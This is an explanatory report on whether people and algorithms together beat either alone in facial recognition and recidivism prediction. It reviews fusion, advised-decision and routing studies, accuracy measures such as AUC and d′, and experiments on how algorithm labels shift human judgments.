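# Human-machine complementarity in facial recognition and recidivism prediction: what the empirical studies establish

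## What counts as a person and an algorithm doing better together?

Human-machine complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together make more accurate judgments than either does alone. This matters because institutions that buy software for difficult judgments often leave the final decision to a person, partly because the law may require it and partly in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. Researchers have tested that hope in many fields. This report covers facial recognition, where people and software decide whether two images show the same face, and the prediction of recidivism, or reoffending, where they estimate who will be arrested again.

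### An officer and a judge

At an electronic passport gate, a camera photographs a traveller and an algorithm compares the picture with the photograph on her passport's chip. The algorithm produces a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the two faces are. The gate's operator sets a threshold, and the gate opens only if the score exceeds it. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more people carrying their own passports.

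An officer watches all this on a screen. At British and European gates, according to Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), the officer handles cases the system cannot resolve, and should also overrule the system when it accepts an impostor or rejects a genuine traveller. The underlying task is deciding whether two photographs show the same person, which psychologists call face matching. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, had projected false acceptances at 0.1% and false rejections at 5–10%. Fysh and Bindemann doubted that these figures held for gates in use, citing reports of gates that rejected many genuine travellers and accepted some men as women.

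A judge must decide whether to release an arrested man before his trial. The case file includes the output of a risk tool, which uses facts such as age and past convictions to score a person's chance of rearrest or of missing court. COMPAS, a commercial tool, scores people from 1 to 10 and sorts the scores into low, medium and high risk. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, has scales from 1 to 6. A high score means that people with similar records were rearrested more often than others. It does not show whether this man will be rearrested, and the judge is free not to follow it.

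### Better than whom?

Suppose the officer makes fewer mistakes with the screen than without it. That is an assistance gain: the person is more accurate with the algorithm's help than unaided. It tells the border force that the software is useful to the officer. It does not tell them that the officer is useful to the software, since the gate might have made fewer mistakes still with nobody watching. Complementarity sets the higher bar, and Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, write it as an inequality between average errors:

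error(together) < min( error(person), error(algorithm) )

They illustrate the gap between the two standards with hypothetical doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, the doctors are off by 0.75 of a grade on average, and the algorithm by 0.5. When the doctors use the algorithm, their average error might be 0.79, which is worse than either alone. It might be 0.53, which is an assistance gain without complementarity because the doctors improve but the algorithm alone is still better. Or it might be 0.45, which is complementarity because it is better than either alone. Each party's accuracy alone is the same in all three cases, so it does not determine how accurate they will be together.

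The terms vary from paper to paper. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), from which Donahue and colleagues take their definition, uses the term "complementary team performance". In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call complementarity "synergy" and the assistance gain "augmentation". They pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found augmentation but not synergy on average. People with an algorithm's help scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person or the algorithm alone.

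One experiment in that pool shows both patterns. People sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an algorithm, a large assistance gain, but the algorithm alone was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the algorithm alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Reporting only people's accuracy with and without the algorithm would have made both results look like successes.

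Which standard to apply depends on the decision. If the law requires a judge to decide, the choice is between a judge with a score and a judge without one, and an assistance gain is a good reason to supply the score. Complementarity is the test when authorities present the officer or the judge as a safeguard against the algorithm's errors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a yes-or-no property, relative to a particular task, dataset and way of working. The same officer and software could therefore pass on sharp photographs and fail on blurred ones. A margin of one face pair in a thousand would count as a pass, so studies should also report the size of the margin.

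### A hundred pairs of faces

Take 100 pairs of photographs. The algorithm gets 10 wrong, the person gets 20 wrong, and on 4 pairs both are wrong. Those figures fix everything else:

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| **Person wrong** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the algorithm would get 96 pairs right, missing only the 4 that both get wrong. This maximum depends on how much their errors overlap. The person could therefore add something, even though they make twice as many errors as the algorithm.

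A real person has to guess when to overrule the algorithm. Suppose the person sees the algorithm's answers and corrects 3 of its 10 errors, but also overturns 8 of its correct answers. The score is then 90 + 3 − 8 = 85. This is an assistance gain of five pairs over the 80 the person got right alone, but five pairs fewer than the algorithm's 90 alone.

When the algorithm is better than the person, the person improves on it only by correcting more errors than they introduce. This means more than half of their overrides must be right, and in the example only 3 of 11 are. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of this rule for yes-or-no decisions, assuming that the final answer stays the same wherever the person and algorithm already agree.

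That test is harder than it sounds, because a person can have a real sense of where the algorithm fails and still make matters worse by acting on it. If the person had picked answers to overturn at random, about 1 in 10 would have been wrong, because the algorithm errs on 10 pairs in 100. Three in 11 is well over twice that rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar shortfall with weaker advice, correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so roughly a third of their overrides were justified, compared with a quarter if they had overridden at random.

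Campagner and Cabitza's clinical data illustrate the rule. In seven sets of medical decisions, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then gave a final answer, so every change of mind can be counted. On heart traces, the clinicians alone were right 59% of the time and the simulated system 70%. The clinicians kept a correct reading despite a wrong output 71 times, and kept a wrong reading despite a correct output 102 times. Their final answers were right 66% of the time, which is again only an assistance gain, because they were more accurate than the clinicians alone but less accurate than the system.

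When the person is more accurate than the algorithm, the two do better together if the algorithm's advice corrects more of the person's errors than it causes. Endoscopists judging video clips of bowel lesions were right 77% of the time alone, compared with 73% for the AI tool. With the tool's advice, they switched from a wrong judgment to the tool's correct one 827 times and from a correct judgment to its wrong one 540 times, and their accuracy rose to 80%.

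### Averaging, advising and dividing the work

Those clinicians made advised decisions, meaning they saw the algorithm's output before they settled on an answer. This is only one way to combine a person with an algorithm.

In fusion, the person and the algorithm judge independently and a formula combines their results, usually by averaging. For example, an examiner might rate a pair of faces on a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), and a statistician converts the algorithm's similarity scores to that scale. If the examiner gives +1, a weak leaning towards "same", and the algorithm's score converts to −3, the average is −1 and the combined answer is "different". Nobody has to decide which judgement to trust, because a hesitant rating pulls the average less than a confident one.

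In an advised decision, the outcome depends on what the person does with the algorithm's answer. Fysh and Bindemann drew attention to this difference from fusion in their review of the evidence on border gates. An earlier study had fused the independent judgments of people and algorithms with near-perfect results, but an officer at a gate checks a verdict the system has already given, so her judgment may no longer be independent of it. The fusion results are therefore poor evidence that a supervised gate works well, and if such a gate performs badly, that does not count against fusion.

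A third arrangement divides the cases, so that only one party decides each of them. The algorithm might settle every pair whose score lies far from the threshold and pass the rest to a person. Computer scientists call this deferral or routing. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, fit it into one formula with averaging:

joint judgment = w × (person's judgment) + (1 − w) × (algorithm's judgment)

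Routing sets the weight w to 1 or 0 for each case, while plain averaging keeps it at one half for every case. In the example of 100 pairs, perfect routing would send the person only the 6 pairs that the person alone gets right, and would get 96 right in total. A real routing rule can use only what is known beforehand, such as how close the score is to the threshold. Passport gates combine two of these arrangements, since the officer decides unresolved cases alone and supervises the others as advised decisions.

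### Measuring accuracy

Real authorities do not treat all errors as equal, as the 100-pair example does. In face matching, a false positive means judging two different people to be the same person, which at a border lets an impostor in. A false negative delays an honest traveller. For a risk tool, a false positive is a defendant flagged as high risk who would not have been rearrested, and who may be jailed as a result.

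Suppose that, in the example, the person corrected 3 errors by stopping impostors the algorithm had let through, and introduced 8 by turning away genuine travellers. Overall accuracy still falls from 90 to 85, but fewer impostors get in. A border force might accept that trade. Researchers who claim complementarity therefore have to say which measure they are using, and studies in these two fields mostly use three measures.

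Accuracy is the share of cases judged correctly. It is easy to inflate because it depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. If 30 of 100 defendants are rearrested, a tool that predicts "no rearrest" for everybody is 70% accurate, even though it cannot tell which defendants are more likely to be rearrested.

The AUC avoids that problem because it measures only ranking, so moving the threshold changes the accuracy but not the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three same-person pairs have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and three different-person pairs have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair. The same-person pair scores higher in eight of them, all but 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or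 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the cases apart. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues sent students to the desks of 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office, where a laptop showed a photograph of either the student or a similar-looking student. The officers accepted 94% of the valid photographs (hits) and 14% of the fraudulent ones (false alarms). These group averages give a d′ of 1.55 − (−1.08), or about 2.6.

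A hypothetical, more suspicious group that accepts only 86% of valid photographs and 6% of fraudulent ones would also have a d′ of 2.6, so it would be as good as the Sydney officers at telling the two apart. With equal numbers of valid and fraudulent photographs, both groups would be right 90% of the time. But if only 10 of 10,000 travellers were impostors, the Sydney officers' rates would give 94% accuracy and the suspicious group's 86%.

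When impostors are rare, most of the people officers stop can be genuine travellers. Among the same 10,000 travellers, officers performing at the Sydney rates would stop about 9 of the 10 impostors, along with some 600 people carrying their own passports, so only about one in 70 stopped travellers would be an impostor. The figure of 10 impostors is invented because, as *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* notes, nobody knows the true scale of the problem at the border.

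### An answer today or an answer in two years

When an officer compares a face with a passport photo, the right answer already exists. White and colleagues knew it for every trial because they had photographed the students themselves. A sharper image, a better algorithm or a more able officer could in principle bring the error rate towards zero.

The judge's question has no answer yet. Rastogi and colleagues separate uncertainty that more information could reduce from randomness in the events themselves. If ten defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest and nothing in the present distinguishes them, the best forecast for each is "no rearrest". On average, that forecast will be wrong for three of the ten, whether a person or an algorithm makes it. Nobody knows exactly how much of reoffending is random in this way, so a risk tool's modest AUC may reflect a poor tool or a limit that no tool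 could exceed.

It is harder to establish whether a prediction of reoffending was correct, even afterwards. Researchers cannot observe reoffending directly, so they usually count rearrests within a fixed period. This count misses undetected crimes and includes arrests of innocent people. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, there is also no record of what he would have done if released.

An override can also mean something different in court than at the gate, for two reasons. At the gate, the person and the algorithm look at much the same thing, a face and a photograph, whereas a judge may learn something from the defendant in the courtroom that no risk tool takes in. Rastogi and colleagues list such private information among the possible sources of complementarity. They also point out that people often pursue aims that a model's designers never encoded. For example, a judge may fully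 accept a forecast of high risk but release the defendant so that he can keep his job. If the defendant is then rearrested, a study that scores the judge's decisions as predictions will count the release as an error.

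## Does averaging independent human and algorithm judgments identify faces better than either alone?

O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (2007), the first researchers to fuse human and machine judgments of faces, used regression to weight the judgments instead of taking a plain average. In *Fusing Face-Verification Algorithms and Humans*, they first combined similarity scores from seven algorithms in the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a test programme for face-recognition software. They repeatedly fitted the weights to part of the data and tested them on the rest. The weighted scores produced half as many errors as the most accurate single algorithm. When the researchers added people's ratings of the same pairs to the regression, the combination became almost perfect.

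Phillips, O'Toole and Narvekar (2008), in *Humans versus Algorithms*, again found that fusing human and machine scores improved identification. But researchers have to estimate learned weights from pairs of photographs already known to show the same person or different people, and those weights may not suit a new set of photographs. The main studies since then have given the person and the algorithm equal weight.

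### How the averaging works

The procedure has five steps.

1. A person rates each pair, for example from −3 to +3, without seeing the algorithm's score.
2. A neural network converts each photograph into a long list of numbers. The closer the two lists are, the higher the pair's similarity score.
3. The researchers rescale the similarity scores to cover the same range as the human ratings.
4. They average the person's rating and the rescaled score for each pair.
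5. They compute the AUC of these averages and compare it with the AUC of the person alone and of the algorithm alone.

For the third step, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, use this formula:

rescaled score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s is the algorithm's score for the pair, s_min and s_max are its lowest and highest scores, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. If the algorithm's scores run from 0.2 to 0.8 and the human ratings from −3 to +3, a pair with a score of 0.35 lies a quarter of the way up the algorithm's range, so its rescaled score is −1.5. If the person rated the pair +2, the average is +0.25, slightly on the "same person" side of zero.

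The formula gives the two judgments equal ranges, but not necessarily equal influence. If one unusual pair had a score of −0.4, the algorithm's range would run from −0.4 to 0.8, and the rescaled score for the pair at 0.35 would rise from −1.5 to +0.75. The algorithm's AUC would not change, because its other scores would stay in the same order. But those scores would now bunch together at the upper end, so the person's ratings would count for more in the average.

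### Examiners, students and four networks

The best-known test of this method comes from a team led by the American standards agency NIST and the University of Texas at Dallas. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 184 people the same 20 pairs of photographs. Five groups took part:

| Group | People | Median AUC |
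|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Reviewers are professionals who make faster, less rigorous comparisons than examiners, often to produce leads for the police. Super-recognisers have an unusual natural ability with faces and no formal training. The fingerprint examiners were a control group with forensic training, but not in comparing faces, and the students represented the general public.

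The students finished in one session, while everyone else had three months, and the examiners and reviewers used their own laboratory tools and methods. The gap between examiners and students therefore reflects time and equipment as well as skill. Scores also varied widely within groups. Each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score.

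The researchers ran four neural networks on the same pairs and named each after its year. A2015 scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and A2016 scored 0.76, the same as the median fingerprint examiner. A2017a scored 0.85, and A2017b scored 0.96, better than 65% of the examiners. None of the networks had trained on photographs from the collection used in the test.

Averaging one examiner's ratings with the scores of A2017b gave a median AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.93 for examiners alone and 0.96 for the network alone, which is complementarity as measured by group medians. This combination was also significantly better than averaging two examiners. The older networks helped less. Averaging an examiner with A2016 or A2017a did about as well as averaging two examiners, and averaging with A2015 brought no improvement over an examiner alone. The pattern was similar for reviewers and super-recognisers.

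Groups of people could reach the same level without software, but they needed more members. The median rose to 1.0 when averaging the judgments of four examiners or three super-recognisers. Averaging ten students' judgments reached only 0.88, below the score of a single typical examiner.

Phillips and colleagues also looked at the errors that would do the most damage in court, those made with high confidence. Examiners gave the top rating of +3 to 0.9% of the different-person pairs (about 4 of 456) and −3 to 1.8% of the same-person pairs. Averaging an individual's judgments with A2017b's lowered the rate of such errors more than averaging two individuals' judgments did. Some of that reduction may be automatic, since an average reaches the end of the scale only when both judgments are extreme.

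### What twenty pairs can show

The test had 12 same-person and 8 different-person pairs, so each AUC is based on only 12 × 8 = 96 comparisons. A2017b's unrounded AUC of 0.958 means it ranked 92 of them correctly, so the rise to 1.0 came from the other four.

Those four misordered comparisons might all involve the same pair of photographs. If one same-person pair scored lower than four of the different-person pairs, and every other pair was in the right order, the AUC would be 92/96. An examiner who ranked one different-person pair above all 12 same-person pairs, but made no other mistakes, would get 12 comparisons wrong and have an AUC of 0.875 instead of 1.0, which is below the median examiner's.

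The test therefore gives much stronger evidence that the gain would hold for other examiners than that it would hold for other faces. With 57 examiners, the gain is unlikely to have depended on one or two gifted individuals. But all 57 averages used the same network's scores for the same 20 pairs. On another 20 pairs, the network might have made no mistakes, or the same mistakes as the examiners.

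The pairs were also chosen to be difficult. They came from 9,307 photographs of 507 people, taken at the University of Notre Dame within one academic year. The researchers first selected pairs that leading algorithms of 2006 or high-performing students got wrong, then narrowed these to pairs that examiners had got wrong under time pressure in an earlier experiment. This kept the test from being too easy, but it means that the scores cannot be used to estimate accuracy at a border or in a police laboratory. The test was short because examiners had said they would be willing to compare 20 pairs in three months, at the pace of real casework.

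### How accurate does the person have to be?

The 2018 results suggested that the partners' relative accuracy matters, since examiners gained from a good network but not from a poor one. The 2025 paper by Phillips and colleagues turns this into a "proximal accuracy rule," which states that two judgments are worth combining only when the two judges are about equally accurate. Earlier studies had found this for pairs of people in visual tasks and for pairs of doctors assessing mammograms and skin lesions, but nobody had tested it for a person paired with a machine.

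The researchers reanalysed human results from two existing tests. One was the 20-pair test from 2018, which they call the Facial Expertise Test (FET). The other was the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test (EFCT), from which they took 84 pairs that participants had seen for 30 seconds each. In half of these pairs, both images showed the same person. The 73 participants were 27 examiners, 32 students and 14 people attending a professional meeting on facial identification. NIST describes a similar selection method for the EFCT, whose designers sorted pairs by their difficulty for algorithms and then by students' results.

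For every pairing of a person with the algorithm, the researchers calculated two numbers:

accuracy gap = | AUC(person) − AUC(algorithm) |

fusion benefit = AUC(average) − AUC(better of the two)

A person and an algorithm are complementary when averaging their judgments gives a higher AUC than either achieves alone, which is called a positive fusion benefit. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between the person and the algorithm widened, with a correlation of −0.90 on the EFCT and −0.85 on the FET. Pairs of people showed the same tendency, with correlations of −0.74 on the EFCT and −0.70 on the FET.

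Part of the correlation between gap and benefit follows from the definitions. The algorithm scored 0.947 on the EFCT, higher than most participants. For those participants, the second formula always subtracts the algorithm's score, so the rule means only that a more accurate person makes a more accurate pair, which is unsurprising. The useful finding is how far below the algorithm a person can score before the benefit disappears.

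On the EFCT, that limit was an AUC gap of 0.092. A person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve on an algorithm at 0.947, but most people below 0.855 made the result worse. On the FET, the limit was 0.188, so a person at 0.770 could still help an algorithm at 0.958. Judging by the 2018 medians and the FET limit, the typical examiner, reviewer and super-recogniser were all accurate enough to help A2017b. The typical fingerprint examiner, at 0.76, fell just short, and the typical student was far below.

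The rule should also apply in reverse, so a person much more accurate than the algorithm should do better alone. Neither test could show this for the algorithms in the 2025 analysis. AUC cannot exceed 1.0, so a person could beat an algorithm with an AUC of 0.947 by at most 0.053, which is well within the range where averaging helps. The best evidence is still the 2018 result for A2015, which had an AUC of 0.68. It was far less accurate than the examiners, and averaging its judgments with theirs did not improve their accuracy.

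### Averaging everyone, or only some

An agency that employs many people could average each person's judgments with the algorithm's, or do so only for people accurate enough to help. Phillips and colleagues compared the two policies. Under the selective policy, which they call "intelligent fusion", they averaged a person's judgments with the algorithm's scores if the accuracy gap was within the limit. Otherwise they used the algorithm's scores alone.

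| Mean AUC | EFCT | FET |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Best possible pairs of people | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Random pairs of people | 0.946 | 0.874 |

On the EFCT, averaging each person's judgments with the algorithm's scored 0.015 higher on average than the algorithm alone. But 18 of the 73 pairings (24.66%) scored lower than the algorithm alone, with the lowest scoring 0.874. An agency that paired all its staff with the algorithm would get better results on average, but about a quarter of them would make the system less accurate. Selective fusion avoids this because it excludes the judgments of anyone outside the limit.

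On the FET, averaging A2017b's judgments with those of participants from all groups scored 0.944, while the algorithm alone scored 0.958. The median of 1.0 reported in 2018 came from the same people, photographs and network, but it covered only facial examiners, whereas the 0.944 also includes students and fingerprint examiners. The 2018 result therefore supports averaging A2017b's judgments with those of facial examiners, but not with those of people in general.

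When everyone was included on the FET, the median pairing scored 0.969, or 93 of the 96 comparisons, only one more than the algorithm got right alone. A minority of bad pairings pulled the mean below the algorithm's score.

The table also shows that careful matching can make the algorithm unnecessary. The researchers used a method from graph theory to divide the whole group into pairs of people with the highest possible average score. On the EFCT, these pairs did as well as selective fusion with the algorithm. On the FET, they did slightly worse because everyone had to have a partner, including the weakest participants. Choosing pairs this way requires knowing how each possible pair would perform, which an agency would have to find out by testing its staff.

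### A limit fitted to its own data

The advantage of selective fusion is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers tried a range of limits, kept the one with the highest average AUC, and reported that average. A very generous limit would include everyone, which is the same as averaging everyone, while a very strict one would exclude almost everyone and leave the algorithm to decide. As long as the range included both extremes, the chosen limit could not do worse than either policy on the same data. The significance tests comparing selective fusion with averaging everyone therefore do not confirm that it would do better on new faces.

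A second problem is that the researchers decided who was accurate enough for fusion using the same pairs they then used to evaluate it. Someone who made a few lucky guesses would look accurate and qualify, and the same guesses would then count in the average. An agency would have to test its officers on one set of faces and work with them on another, so some of that luck would not carry over. The FET would be particularly poor for selecting people, since one misjudged pair can change a person's score by more than 0.1.

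The two limits also differ by a factor of two. If an agency had applied the EFCT's limit of 0.092 to the FET, it would have excluded everyone who scored between 0.770 and 0.866, although the FET analysis suggests that such people can still help. Applying the FET's limit to the EFCT would have admitted people who mostly made the results worse. Averaging helped in both tests when the person and the algorithm were similarly accurate, but an agency cannot simply adopt either test's limit.

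*Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, used the more accurate partner's judgment when the accuracy gap was too large, instead of always using the algorithm's. It found nearly the same correlation, but from the same EFCT data, so it is not a replication. A convincing test would set the limit on the gap and measure everyone's accuracy before testing them on new faces.

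The benefit of averaging also depends on the algorithm. The network in the EFCT analysis was A2015, the weakest of the four in the 2018 study. Its AUC was 0.947 on the EFCT but only 0.68 on the harder FET, which shows how much an AUC depends on the photographs. A later network correctly classified all 168 pairs in the full EFCT. Averaging in a human's judgments could not improve that network's score on this test, and a careless human's could lower it.

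### How much room do better algorithms leave?

Combining human and algorithm judgments can improve on the algorithm alone only where the algorithm makes mistakes, and it makes few on good photographs. ArcFace, a widely used network, is 99.78% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs of public figures, so even a perfect human partner could raise its accuracy by only 0.22 percentage points. Paid online workers have scored 99.2% on the same set.

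Harder photographs leave more room for people to improve on an algorithm's answers. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (Knoche and Rigoll, 2023) tested three networks on four sets of 6,000 photograph pairs. The sets covered differences in age, differences in pose, masks, and uneven image quality. Sixty volunteers judged the pairs on which the networks were least certain, along with a sample of the others. The person's answer replaced the network's only when the network's certainty was low and the person was more certain by a set margin. Because the answers were not averaged, this method is closer to routing than to fusion, but it does show how many of the remaining errors people can correct.

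The gains ranged from nothing to 2.35 percentage points. The largest was for an ArcFace model on masked faces, which rose from 73.53% to 75.88% after the researchers drew on 1,871 human answers. Another of the three networks scored 91.30% on the same faces with no human help. Anyone using the first network would have gained far more by changing software than by adding people. The fairer comparison is with the best network for each set:

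| Photographs | Best network alone | With human answers | Human answers used | Net gain, of 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different ages | 96.03% | 96.13% | 17 | 6 |
| Different poses | 92.75% | 92.82% | 125 | 4 |
| Masks | 91.30% | 91.35% | 325 | 3 |
| Uneven quality | 95.12% | 95.28% | 172 | 10 |

On masked faces, 325 human answers brought a net gain of 3 correct pairs. The network still made about 520 mistakes on that set, so there were plenty of errors to correct, but the volunteers were poor at finding them. In a preliminary test with pairs of varied difficulty, they had been right only 67% of the time. Knoche and Rigoll do not explain how they chose the three certainty settings in their rule or report testing them on new pairs.

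Averaging might work better with specialists' judgments. Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, tested 61 examiners, 39 professional teams and 84 untrained people on 20 difficult pairs in which one of the two faces wore a real mask. The examiners and teams had eight weeks and could use their usual tools. Untrained people judged 57.5% of the pairs correctly, examiners 74.8% and teams 79.6%. Teams were wrong on 9.2% of pairs and recorded the rest as inconclusive, while individual examiners were wrong on 16.4%. Six algorithms also achieved high accuracy on the task. These results make examiners better candidates than untrained people for fusion on masked faces, but the teams' advantage came from professionals working together, so it is not direct evidence about averaging their judgments with an algorithm's.

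In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (2025), Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo averaged the scores of two networks, ArcFace and LightCNN, on a collection with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces. Together, the networks were 93.5% accurate. The researchers then collected judgments from three online workers for each of 543 pairs. They calculated that having people review the 10% of pairs with the least certain network scores would raise accuracy by about 3% and correct 148 mistakes.

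This too is a form of routing, and the estimated gain depends partly on a small sample. The workers saw all 363 pairs that the networks had got wrong but only 180 of the many pairs they had got right, so the researchers counted each of those 180 as 28 pairs. The estimate therefore uses people's actual corrections of the networks' errors but extrapolates how many correct answers people would have changed to wrong ones. A few more mistakes among the 180 would have reduced the gain considerably.

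People corrected the networks' false matches far more often than their false rejections. When the networks had wrongly matched two different people, the workers' average judgment was wrong only 4.8% of the time, but the workers wrongly rejected about 30% of the same-person pairs they saw. Knoche and Rigoll found a similar imbalance in their preliminary test, where volunteers were right on 83% of different-person pairs and 51% of same-person pairs. Some of this is a general tendency to answer "different", which a border force worried mainly about impostors might accept.

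All these networks are published research models. Commercial systems may be more accurate, which would leave less for people to correct. Human input could still help, since an algorithm that rarely fails on passport photographs can fail on a blurred image from a street camera. But there is little evidence for averaging on such images. In 2018, Phillips and colleagues listed low-quality images, video and changes of viewpoint as topics for future work, and the 2025 analysis again used near-frontal photographs.

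### Faces of different races

A person's accuracy can also change with the face in front of them. People often find it harder to tell apart faces of another race, a tendency that psychologists call the other-race effect. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues had each pair judged by one White, one Black and one Asian worker, and compared their error rates with those of the networks:

| Error rate | White faces | Black faces | Asian faces |
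|---|---|---|---|
| White workers | 10% | 45% | 20% |
| Black workers | 55% | 4% | 2% |
| Asian workers | 18% | 6% | 9% |
| Networks | 9% | 7% | 9% |

White and Black workers differed most when judging each other's faces. The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. Asian workers made slightly fewer errors on Black faces than on Asian ones, and Black workers made the fewest errors of all on Asian faces. The networks' error rates were nearly equal across the three groups. The exact percentages deserve little confidence because only 543 pairs were divided among so many combinations, and the researchers describe the evidence for the effect as partial.

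Even so, the differences raise a problem for the proximal accuracy rule, which compares a person's overall accuracy with the algorithm's. An officer could be close enough to the algorithm on a mixed set of faces and still be far below it on one group. Averaging would then improve results overall but make them worse for that group. White workers in this study made errors about as often as the networks on White faces, but more than six times as often as the networks on Black faces. An agency could apply the rule separately to each group of faces, but it would need a much longer test than the FET to measure an officer's accuracy on each one.

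Averaging would also require agencies to change how they work, because officers or examiners would have to record a rating before seeing the algorithm's score, and someone would have to keep testing their accuracy. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people match low-resolution faces, leaves fused judgments out of its comparisons partly because it found no evidence that anyone uses them operationally.

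## Do people who are shown the algorithm's answer match faces better than the algorithm?

Officers who supervise passport gates see the algorithm's answer before they decide, so experiments in which people see the answer first are closer to current practice than experiments on fusion. The results of these experiments are much less encouraging than the results for fusion.

In the first of these experiments, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) placed an invented label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved" beside each pair of faces. The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for 20%. Participants were most accurate on the correctly labelled pairs, and correct labels helped even those who had been told to ignore them. After a round with only correct labels and feedback on their own answers, participants relied on the labels more and made more errors when wrong ones returned.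 Officers watching face-recognition gates that are nearly always right may likewise come to rely on them more and make more errors when the gates are wrong.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked people to rate the similarity of 12 pairs of faces, shown with identity labels that were right half the time. The ratings moved towards the label whether it was right or wrong. Participants trusted computers more than they trusted other people at this task, but the supposed source of the labels made no difference to their performance. Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, report that a later study replicated the result and found a stronger effect when the faces were masked.

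### What a label changes

A viewer answers "same" when two faces look similar enough to pass a personal threshold. Howard and colleagues found that the labels moved this threshold, so people answered "same" more readily when the label was "same" and less readily when it was "different". The labels did not change people's sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they can tell faces apart.

For example, take a viewer with a d′ of 1.5 who leans towards neither answer and gets 77% of pairs right without labels. Suppose that each label moves the threshold by half a unit on the bell-curve scale used for d′. If Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, then:

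accuracy with a correct label = Φ(1.5/2 + 0.5) = 89%

accuracy with a wrong label = Φ(1.5/2 − 0.5) = 60%

With labels that are right half the time, as in Howard's experiment, the viewer's average accuracy is 75%, slightly worse than with no labels. With labels that are right 97.6% of the time, it is 89%. Accuracy rises because the labels the viewer leans towards are right more often, though the viewer is no better at comparing faces. Sensitivity calculated over all the pairs would also rise, because the labels carry information about the right answers, but among pairs with the same label the viewer would distinguish matches from non-matches no better than before.

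Neither study could establish whether people improve on a good system. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, pointed out that neither had measured how well the same participants matched faces unaided. The invented systems were also far less accurate than real ones, and the researchers had chosen the systems' errors at random, whereas a real network errs on pairs that are hard for it to tell apart.

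### Planted errors

Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments to fill these gaps, and published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They used the 168 pairs of the EFCT and a network developed at the University of Surrey. The network got every pair right, leaving no errors for people to correct, so they simulated a system that gave the network's real answers on most pairs and the opposite answer on a few. In the first four experiments, they reversed the answers on the pairs closest to the network's decision threshold, where it had come nearest to making a mistake.

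The researchers recruited adults in Britain online and paid them £2.50. Each participant judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the screen showing "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different". A control group saw the word "offline" instead. In every experiment, the researchers asked participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. In most, they also told participants exactly how accurate it was.

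In Experiment 1a, the system made two errors in 84 pairs, so it was 97.6% accurate. The 53 participants who saw its answers improved from 75.5% to 83.5%, while the control group stayed at about 75%. Seeing the answers clearly helped, but the aided participants still scored 14 percentage points below the system.

Most of that shortfall came from overruling correct answers. The average aided participant got about 14 pairs wrong and the system got two wrong, so the average participant must have overruled at least about 12 of the system's correct answers, or roughly one in seven. Even if participants had caught both of the system's errors, only about one in eight of their overrides would have been right. To beat the system, they needed more than half of their overrides to be right.

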